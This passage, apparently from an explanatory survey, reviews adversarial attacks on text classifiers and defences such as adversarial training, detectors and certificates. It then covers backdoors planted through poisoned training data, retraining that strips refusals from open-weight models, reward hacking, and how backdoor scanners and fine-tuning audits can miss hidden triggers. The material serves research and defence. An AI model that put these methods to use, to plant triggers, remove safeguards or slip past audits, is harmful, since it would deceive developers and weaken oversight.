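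The attacks were better at preserving a text's label than at making the text look natural. Readers suspected 60.3% of the altered texts of being computer-altered, against 21.43% of the originals, and TextFooler was no better than average here. Unclear meaning seems to make readers suspicious. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated as not clear and 25.5% of those they rated as very clear. Texts with more altered words also looked more suspicious, although readers labelled them just as accurately.

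The 60.3% figure could be too high for attacks in everyday use. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and no text was longer than 50 words. Their questionnaire also told people that computer-altered texts existed, which makes readers more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary email.

### Substitutions written by people

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to attack a classifier of film reviews, to test whether the algorithms are just bad at choosing words. The workers could replace single words in a review but not add or remove any, and after each attempt they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. They fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews when they were free to ignore the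 meaning, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

A second group of people then rated the results. Only 58% of the workers' successful texts had kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. TextFooler had also fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews. The workers' texts read about as naturally as the machine-generated ones. The workers needed far fewer queries, about 11 per successful text compared with TextFooler's 515, though the 11 excludes queries that the experimenters used to highlight important words for them.

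TextFooler does well here even though its success rate collapsed under Morris's constraints, because readers in the two studies answered different questions. In one review, the writer complained that big stars had appeared in "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of the sentence is a complaint. The altered text would probably fail a strict test of meaning, but the review is still negative, so the classifier is wrong to label it positive.

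### Filtering out invalid examples

If many altered texts are invalid, a test made from them will make classifiers look worse than they are. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark (a shared set of test questions). They ran a range of attacks on five language tasks and filtered the results in two stages. First, a program kept only examples that fooled all three of the models they attacked, and dropped word-swapped examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in only if at least four of them chose the original label.

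About 90% of the examples were discarded, most of them by the program before anyone read them. Wang and colleagues' summary therefore overstates the case when it says that around 90% changed the meaning or misled people. Their detailed figures imply that people rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they read, depending on the task. People rejected misspellings less often than synonyms. On film-review sentences, they rejected about 22% of the examples from TextBugger, which misspells words, and 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

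Even these rates may understate how often the attacks preserve meaning. A text that changes the answers of three models at once is more likely than most to have changed in meaning, so the first filter may have let through a disproportionate share of bad examples. Most attempts to make a valid adversarial example fail, but the examples that survived were still hard for models. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 60.86 points on the finished benchmark, which also includes some examples written by people, compared with 92.67 on the ordinary version of the tasks.

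### Texts rewritten by language models

Modern language models can rephrase a sentence better than attacks that swap one word at a time. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes an attack in which language models rephrase a text. The attack splits the result into small changes, such as "surge in" for "rise of", and applies them until the classifier changes its answer. In 350 cases, two linguists compared the results with those of the strongest word-swapping attack. When they had a preference, they chose the model's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of text. The two attacks were roughly even on naturalness, with the model's version preferred 40% to 59% of the time.

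A preference for one attack over another doesn't show that either is good enough, and the less preferred attack can be very weak. *BeamAttack*, a word-swapping method entered in a contest to fool misinformation detectors, did well on automatic scores. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that when people checked a sample of its altered texts, 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This is probably because the attack took its substitutes from a masked language model and also deleted words, both familiar problems. Nearly all of the sampled texts were aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have led to more drastic changes.

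*Q-FAKER* (2025) reports a more favourable result for text generated by a language model. A small panel of four evaluators found that its altered texts kept their meaning and read more naturally. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o instead of people to rate film-review sentences altered by five attacks that use only the classifier's label. GPT-4o rated just 28% to 38% of the sentences as fluent, so newer word-swapping attacks evidently still produce text that reads unnaturally.

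Models that rewrite text freely can also change its tone. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models reworded truthful and deceptive statements. The models' versions scored 15.31 points higher than the originals on a measure of tone, while people's scored 0.95 points lower.

In two examples from Sultana and colleagues, the meaning changed as well. In one, a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a government loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it, which a fact-checker would have to assess separately. In the other, a model removed the offensive language from a hateful tweet, as another model had instructed.

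### When odd wording doesn't matter

Not every attacker needs natural-sounding text. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should name at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. This standard should also cover the rule that altered text must sound natural. Morris and colleagues describe a situation where that rule doesn't apply, the sharing of pirated PDFs. The people who download an altered file know that someone has tampered with it and don't care, as long as they can still read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise say that the right criteria depend on the threat model, and that an attack needs no human check if the target system neither involves nor affects people.

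Natural text matters most when the attacker has to deceive the reader as well as the filter. A phishing email or fake news story has to keep its message and avoid looking strange, so the suspicion that Dyrmishi's readers felt is a handicap for the attacker. Suspecting an odd text isn't quite the same as disbelieving it, though. A plagiarist who rewords an essay to get past a plagiarism checker also needs good grammar, because a teacher may read it.

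Someone who posts abuse only needs the victim to understand it. The doubled letters and stray full stops that got past Perspective look odd, but the insult is still easy to recognise. Similarly, clumsy wording in spam loses the sender some replies at most. A study that rejects every suspicious text will therefore underestimate the danger from these attackers.

If no person reads the text at all, even a gibberish trigger will do.

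## Making text classifiers robust

A developer who expects attackers to reword texts can train the classifier on reworded texts, try to detect such texts before the classifier answers, or prove that no rewording within certain limits will change the answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences into much the same groups and reports that most of the research has been on training.

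### Training on altered texts

The simplest method is data augmentation. The developer makes altered copies of each training text, gives them the original's label, and trains the classifier on originals and copies together. Adversarial training goes further by attacking the classifier while it is still learning and training it on the texts that cause the most trouble. Ideally the developer would solve

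minimise, over θ, the average over all training texts of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, y is the correct label, L measures the error, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attacker's search problem, and the developer has to solve it again for every text each time the classifier changes.

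The set S(x) is far too large to cover. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight near-synonyms, much as Alzantot's genetic attack does. Half of the IMDB reviews then had at least 10³¹ versions. When Jia and colleagues added four random versions of each review to a small neural network's training data, its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Adding as many as 64 versions still didn't make it very robust. Augmentation worked better on textual entailment, raising accuracy under attack from about 40% to about 70%, probably because the attacker could change only one short sentence, which has far fewer versions.

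Adversarial training uses altered texts chosen to make the classifier err, rather than texts altered at random, but finding them takes time. The genetic attack needed over three hours for 1,000 reviews, so Jia and colleagues considered it too slow to run at every training step. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a quick version of their own attack in training, but a more thorough search still found changes that fooled the trained classifier.

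A faster method alters the word vectors instead of the words. At each step, the training program shifts the vectors in the direction that most increases the error, and the classifier has to learn to give the right answer anyway. Unlike an attacker, the developer doesn't need the shifted vectors to match real words. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) includes one such method in a comparison on IMDB reviews. A synonym attack called PWWS cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.6%, while a classifier trained with this method was still 74.0% accurate. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 84.8%.

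### Search tools and reward models

A classifier trained against one kind of attack may still be open to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on retrievers, rerankers and reward models, which all score texts. A retriever finds passages that might answer a search query, and a reranker sorts them by relevance. An advertiser or propagandist might try to get an irrelevant passage to the top of that list. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and those scores guide the chatbot's fine-tuning. Here the chatbot acts as the attacker, because training pushes it towards any answer that scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

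Tamber and colleagues trained rerankers against four kinds of change, separately and together. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column gives the quality of ordinary search results (higher is better).

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
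| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Shifted word vectors | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on inserted text nearly eliminated insertion attacks but gave no protection against edits and swaps. Training on edits and swaps didn't help against inserted text. Combining the two kinds of training protected against both, though not always as well as training for one attack alone.

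The success rates are high partly because the attacker could try 256 candidates in each of up to 512 rounds. Against simple edits, the combined training raised the average number of rounds from 122 to 273, which is a real obstacle if every query costs money or risks discovery. The low rates for inserted sentences probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences at random and counted how often the score went up, whereas a real attacker would look for one that raised it.

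None of this training made the search results worse. But Tamber and colleagues chose the training strength that gave the lowest error on unaltered texts, which partly ruled out a decline in advance. Stronger training might protect better but make the search results worse.

They also used their reward models to fine-tune a chatbot, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model compared the answers and chose those of the chatbot trained with a robust reward model in 46.3% of cases and those of the chatbot trained with an ordinary one in 42.6%, with ties in the rest. The difference is small, but it favored the robust reward models in all four comparisons. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also drifted less from the original model, which would be expected if training had exploited fewer flaws in those reward models.

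### Detecting altered texts

Developers can add a detector, which checks a text before anyone relies on the classifier's answer, without retraining the classifier. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) based their detector on the observation that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In IMDB reviews altered by the genetic attack, the substitutes were typically about a twelfth as frequent in the training texts as the words they replaced, even excluding substitutes that never appeared there. The gap was at least as large when a program picked words and synonyms at random, so it seems to arise because most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word.

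The detector reverses this substitution. It looks for words in the text X that are rarer than a chosen limit and replaces each with its most frequent near-synonym, provided that word is more common. This gives a second text, X′. The detector then flags X if

f_y(X) − f_y(X′) > γ

where y is the label that the classifier gave to X, f_y is its confidence in that label, and γ is a threshold. In one example, a review began as "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled positive. An attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the classifier now labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector put the two original words back, and confidence in the negative label fell to about 0.1%. A fall that large is well above any sensible threshold.

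Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unaltered texts in a set they kept for tuning. They then measured the detector's F1 score, given here as a percentage, with RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, as the classifier. On IMDB, the detector scored 91.4% against a simple synonym attack, 85.4% against the genetic attack and 82.3% against PWWS. The highest score is somewhat inflated, because they had used the same simple attack to choose the limit for rare words. On reviews of about one sentence, the scores against these three attacks were 80.3%, 67.7% and 74.2%. When substitutes unknown from training were left out, the difference in frequency between original words and substitutes was also less clear in these short reviews, which may partly explain the lower scores.

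These scores come from test sets in which half of the texts were altered. On IMDB, the detector caught 81.5% of the texts altered by the genetic attack and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the unaltered ones. If one text in a hundred on a real website were altered, about 92% of the flagged texts would be unaltered. Sending every flagged text to human moderators would waste much of their time.

The website could instead run the classifier on the repaired text X′. This raised accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by the genetic attack from 47.7% to 80.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.2 percentage points (1.8 on the short reviews).

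An attacker could respond by using only substitutes that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left few words to choose from. Mozes and colleagues did not establish how well the detector would do against the attacks that still succeeded.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for words that don't fit the sentence, whether or not they are rare. It uses ELECTRA, a ready-made language model trained to identify which words in a text another model had replaced, which is almost exactly what a detector needs to do. RTD-Guard hides the five tokens that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, runs the classifier on the text with and without them, and flags the text if confidence in the original label changes by more than about 0.3.

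The next table shows the share of altered IMDB reviews that each detector caught when set to flag 10% of unaltered ones. The classifier was BERT.

| Attack | Frequency-guided | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.6% | 98.5% |
| PWWS | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| TextFooler with Morris's stricter rules | 72.6% | 96.3% |

BAE's masked language model tends to suggest common words, so word frequency is a poor way to identify its substitutes. RTD-Guard was also faster than the frequency-guided method, taking 35.3 seconds rather than 78.3 to process 2,444 news items. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds.

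Some detectors hide the words that matter most to the classifier, but this works less well than hiding the words that look most out of place. In an unaltered review, the words that matter most usually carry the opinion, so hiding them also changes the classifier's confidence and causes a false alarm. The words that look most out of place in an unaltered text are more often names or technical terms, and hiding them does little harm.

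Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on attacks meant to fool the classifier. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could also reject any substitute that the detector flags. Zhang, Hong and colleagues warn in *Text-CRS* (2023) that adaptive attacks can break defences that have only been tested against particular attacks. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a word-swapping attack on the detector itself, which sets it off while the classifier still gives the right answer. If a website automatically discards flagged texts, an attacker who can alter someone else's text could use this attack to get it discarded.

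### Proving robustness with intervals

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer to a text x and to every altered version in a stated set S(x). It therefore rules out any successful attack within that set, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A set of 10³¹ versions is too large to check one by one, so Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition that calculates the lowest and highest values the classifier's score could take across the set.

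Suppose a classifier labels a review positive when its score is above zero, and calculates

score = 2a − b + 0.3

where a and b are numbers from the review's word vectors. Across all the allowed synonyms, a lies between −0.1 and 0.5 and b between −0.4 and 0. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, which gives 2 × (−0.1) − 0 + 0.3 = 0.1. It is highest at 2 × 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7. The score therefore always lies in [0.1, 1.7], and the positive label is certain whichever synonyms the attacker picks.

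A real network has many layers, and the method passes the intervals from each layer to the next. The result is safe but can be too pessimistic, because the method treats a and b as independent. If the only synonym with a = −0.1 also has b = −0.4, that word's score is 0.5, and no real word produces the lower limit of 0.1. If the formula had 0.1 in place of 0.3, the lower limit would be −0.1, and the method could not certify the review even if every real synonym gave a positive score.

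These errors add up from layer to layer, so the method proves almost nothing about an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to have narrow intervals, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × upper limit on the worst-case error

where κ sets the weight of the second term. They started with intervals much narrower than the real ones and widened them gradually. The table shows the results for one type of network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

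| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy proved for all allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the two columns, because the genetic attack may miss some changes that would work and the intervals may be too pessimistic. For the network with interval training, the two figures are less than a percentage point apart. Calculating the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds. Interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long.

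Making the classifier treat all synonyms as the same word would make swapping them pointless, but it can also group words with quite different meanings, because a synonym of a synonym may not be a synonym of the original word. When Jia and colleagues tried this, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Proving robustness by voting

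Interval bounds require access to every calculation inside the classifier, and they don't suit models that split words into pieces, as BERT does. Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's predictions. It makes many random variations of a text, runs the classifier on each one, and takes the majority prediction.

In one version, the program keeps a few words at random and hides the rest. Suppose it keeps 4 words of a 20-word review each time, and an attacker has altered one word. The altered word is among the 4 in 20% of cases (4/20). In the other 80%, the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack, and gives the same answer. The attacker can therefore shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points. With two classes, if more than 70% of the votes on a review are for "positive", altering one word can't bring that share down to 50%, so the classification stays the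 same.

For a text of n words, of which the program keeps s and the attacker alters d, the largest possible shift is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. With two altered words in the example, Δ is 0.37 and the vote has to exceed 87%. With three it is 0.51, and even a unanimous vote proves nothing. Keeping only 2 words out of 20 would lower Δ for three altered words to 0.28, but the classifier would then have to judge each review from two words. In practice the program estimates the vote from a sample of perhaps 1,000 variations, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 95%.

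*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) swaps words for random near-synonyms instead of hiding them. If "good" and "great" have nearly the same list of replacements, two reviews that differ only in this word will produce nearly the same variations, and so nearly the same votes. The certificate holds even if the attacker alters every word in the text, as long as each substitute is on a fixed list of synonyms. When words are hidden instead, the certificate covers only a limited number of altered words, but each can become any other word.

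Ye and colleagues applied their method to BERT and proved its answers correct for 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Without the defence, BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after TextFooler altered them. On Amazon reviews, with a smaller network, the certified share was 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bound propagation. On IMDB, interval bound propagation reached 79.74% in their tests and 74.2% in Jia's own. The two studies used different synonym lists, and a certified percentage is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which changes it covers.

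Adding randomness increases the share of reviews that can be certified, but too much lowers both accuracy and certification. With up to 20 possible replacements per word, Ye's smaller network was right on 88.47% of unaltered IMDB reviews and certified on 65.58%. With 100, it was right on 88.09% and certified on 81.16%. With 1,000, both figures dropped to around 66%, because the variations contained little information about the original review.

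### Certificates for language models and other recent methods

Voting uses only the model's answers, so it also works with a language model available only through a company's interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-3.5. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 variations by hiding some words and filling the gaps with synonyms. It groups the variations by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes the vote within it. Dropping variations whose meaning differs from the original tends to make the vote more decisive, which allows a stronger certificate.

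On average, CluCERT certified GPT-3.5's answer against changes to 3.51 words in news items and 1.58 words in short film reviews. An earlier method that only hides words averaged 2.78 and 1.24. On school mathematics problems, where changing one word can change the answer, CluCERT averaged 1.16. These figures are low, and attacks still worked when Wang and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna, an open-weight model. The misspelling attack TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of the short reviews.

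The certified radii are probably best read as estimates rather than guarantees, for two reasons. First, the certificates apply to the shortened text, and an altered word in the original could change which words the language model keeps. Second, the proof assumes that if the attacker altered only hidden words, the original and altered texts produce identical variations. That is true if the words stay hidden, but CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms, and if it looks up synonyms of the hidden word, an altered word can produce different ones.

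Bouri and colleagues went back to small networks and a calculation closer to interval bounds. They limit both how steeply the classifier's output can change and how quickly that steepness can itself change. If an attack moves the input by δ, the output F changes by at most

Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

where M_j is the steepest possible slope in direction j and T_jk is the greatest possible curvature. Training then keeps both as small as possible. But because M_j limits the slope everywhere, the first sum is already a valid limit without the second, and adding a positive term can only loosen it. Any benefit from controlling curvature must therefore come from its effect on training, not from a tighter proof.

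Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 percentage points more than their earlier method, which limited only the slope. They ran one attack on 1,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and counted how many it still got right, so the figure isn't a certificate in the usual sense. The new training also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts to 63.3%, from 72.6% with normal training, so only about 57% of all texts would be both correctly labelled and safe from that attack. If the earlier method's figure was calculated in the same way, the equivalent share is 49%, and the gain shrinks to about 8 points. On IMDB, with the same type of network, the earlier method would do better, at 76% against 73%.

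### Changes outside the assumed set

A certificate covers only the set of changes it assumes. Jia's certificate covers replacing words with listed near-synonyms, but not adding or deleting words. The method could in principle handle misspellings, though each word has many more misspellings than synonyms. Ye's certificate doesn't apply if an attacker uses even one word that isn't on the list. Neither certificate covers padding a message with innocent words, an old spammers' trick, or using a language model to rewrite the whole sentence.

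Zhang and colleagues extend certification to more kinds of change by adding a different kind of randomness for each. They shuffle words to cover reordering, blank out word vectors at random to cover deletion, and add random noise to the vectors to cover insertion. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks. Each certificate only guarantees the classifier's prediction against changes up to a certain size.

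The set of allowed substitutions can also be too large. Morris's readers found that many supposed synonyms change a text's meaning. If the set lets an attacker replace a favourable word with an unfavourable one, a certified classifier will still label the review positive when a reader would judge it negative. The certificate is mathematically sound, but the classifier has been trained to give the same label to texts that should be labelled differently.

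Other certificates depend on how much access the attacker has. *SMSR* (2026) describes a defence for assistants that store notes from past conversations and look up the most relevant ones when a user asks something new. An attacker may have planted some of those notes, so the defence applies the reasoning behind hiding words at random to notes instead. It assumes that the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of the notes that the assistant might look up. That depends on who can write to the assistant's memory, and cannot be verified from the notes alone.

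## Tampering through training data and fine-tuning

An attacker who can influence how a model is trained doesn't need to search for wording that fools it. An outsider can slip examples into data that someone else will train on, so that the developer unknowingly builds in the misbehaviour. This attacker has to stay hidden and make do with few examples. Someone who holds a copy of a model, or pays a company for the right to fine-tune one, can retrain it to stop refusing. They choose all the new training data and mainly have to avoid damaging the model's abilities.

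### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on film reviews from the web, using the star ratings as labels. An outsider has posted five-star reviews containing the nonsense word "velquist", many of which call the film dreadful. The usual rule that "dreadful" means a negative review gives the wrong label for those reviews. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce such errors, so in addition to the ordinary rules, the classifier learns that "velquist" means a positive review. No honest review contains the word, so nothing in the data contradicts this rule. After training, the classifier labels any review containing "velquist" as positive.

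The company then tests the classifier on reviews it had set aside. None of them contains the nonsense word, so the accuracy looks normal, as it would in a larger test of the same kind. The poisoned SpamBayes filter, by contrast, blocked legitimate mail that its users would soon notice was missing. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that behaviour that depends on a trigger can also persist through safety training.

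*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces trigger words in text classifiers to work from 2019 and 2020. By 2021 researchers had made triggers out of a sentence's style or grammatical structure, which leaves no odd word to notice. Besides changing a label, a backdoor in a chatbot might make the model answer harmful requests or write insecure code.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to tamper with a model. One 2024 experiment used 0.1%, which for a model with 13 billion parameters could mean 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents. If the assumption were right, larger models would be safer simply because they train on more text.

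In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning on 72 models that they trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with random gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

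The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a standard score of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text didn't protect them.

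In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

It is still unclear whether 250 documents would be enough against a commercial chatbot. The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training (the initial training on a huge body of general text) survives realistic safety training. When they continued training one model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language from English to German slowly weakened. Anthropic had earlier found backdoors that survived safety training, but had not planted them during pre-training.

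An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, about 0.27% of one typical training dataset. That is over a thousand times the share of the largest model's training data that 250 documents made up, so access to the data is probably not the main obstacle.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

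More clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German, for a user called Michael. The experiment relied on an earlier finding that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by another copy of the same model.

A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to no others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

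They explain the result with a simple model, which in outline is

strength of trait = a × task + b × trigger

where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and "trigger" is 1 if it mentions Michael. In every poisoned example both are 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data. Training tends to credit the task, which makes a large and b small, and the trait stays hidden when someone mentions Michael in an ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the task without the trigger or the trait. They force a down to 0, so b has to be 1.

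The sentiment classifier's training data had this contrast from the start, because most of the reviews didn't contain the nonsense word. An image classifier also showed the effect, so the effect doesn't depend on one model learning from another's text. The increase was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating a grading program, using a prompt that asked it to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the share of broadly misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

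A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone might therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean data.

### Looking for triggers

Screening the training data one example at a time would also miss these number lists, since each one looks harmless. Developers can instead examine the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs of a backdoor. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It tends to reproduce poisoned examples from its training data. And it often responds to part of the trigger, so a search doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft's scanner collects text that the model has memorised and checks fragments of it for these signs.

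According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. All the backdoors in this test produced a fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the response varies, as with insecure code.

The scanner also depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A topic expressed in many ways probably gives the model less to memorise than a fixed phrase does.

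Another method reads the trigger from the model's parameters without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, all in small models. When the attacker adapted to the method, it recovered none of 16 triggers, and hiding the trigger did not make the backdoor less effective.

A defender can also check each prompt as it arrives. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people attach to a model to change its behaviour. The detector rejected 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and let 96.6% of clean prompts through. ONION, an older detector, rejected 72.1% of prompts with a trigger and let 94.4% of clean ones through. Even LoRAScan's detector would block about one clean prompt in thirty, which is a lot for a busy service.

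Finding the part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

### Why retraining removes refusals

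Someone who has a copy of a model can retrain it to answer harmful requests, without needing a trigger. Pre-training gives a model its knowledge, and safety training mostly teaches it when not to use that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain underneath. The retraining therefore has to teach the model very little, and in one earlier experiment ten training examples were enough.

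In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, because a model that answers everything but has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. When they dropped this limit, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

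With the limit in place, the most damaging attack on each model still raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, far higher than before the tampering. Even a Mistral model that already scored 0.64 rose to 0.90. Meta's Llama models were also vulnerable, despite substantial safety training. Size didn't help either, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 in a preliminary test.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A business that adapts a model to its own documents can therefore make it less safe by accident.

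### Checks on fine-tuning services

Some companies keep a model's parameters private but let customers fine-tune the model on data they upload. These companies can inspect the data before training and test the model afterwards. Both checks can fail, because an attacker can choose examples that look harmless individually, and can train the model to misbehave only under conditions that an ordinary safety test doesn't include.

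Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to detect malicious fine-tuning. The agent could read the training data, compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and adapt a standard safety test to anything suspicious it found in the data. They tested it on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. Basic content moderation of the training data caught none of the malicious jobs. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs in which the agent detected the attack.

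| What the agent could use | With no false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, both models, adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, is uncertain because it allows a 1% false alarm rate, which is a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs. Allowing none cuts detection to 6.2%. The agent without the full set of tools detected slightly less at the 1% rate but far more when no false alarms were allowed. Some of the false alarms had a real basis, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues intended the audit to happen before the customer can use the model, and a company could add monitoring afterwards.

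### Open-weight models and tamper-resistant training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it on their own computer, where the developer can't inspect the data, filter the answers or withdraw the model. Any protection therefore has to be in the parameters before release. Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it has become much easier and more popular.

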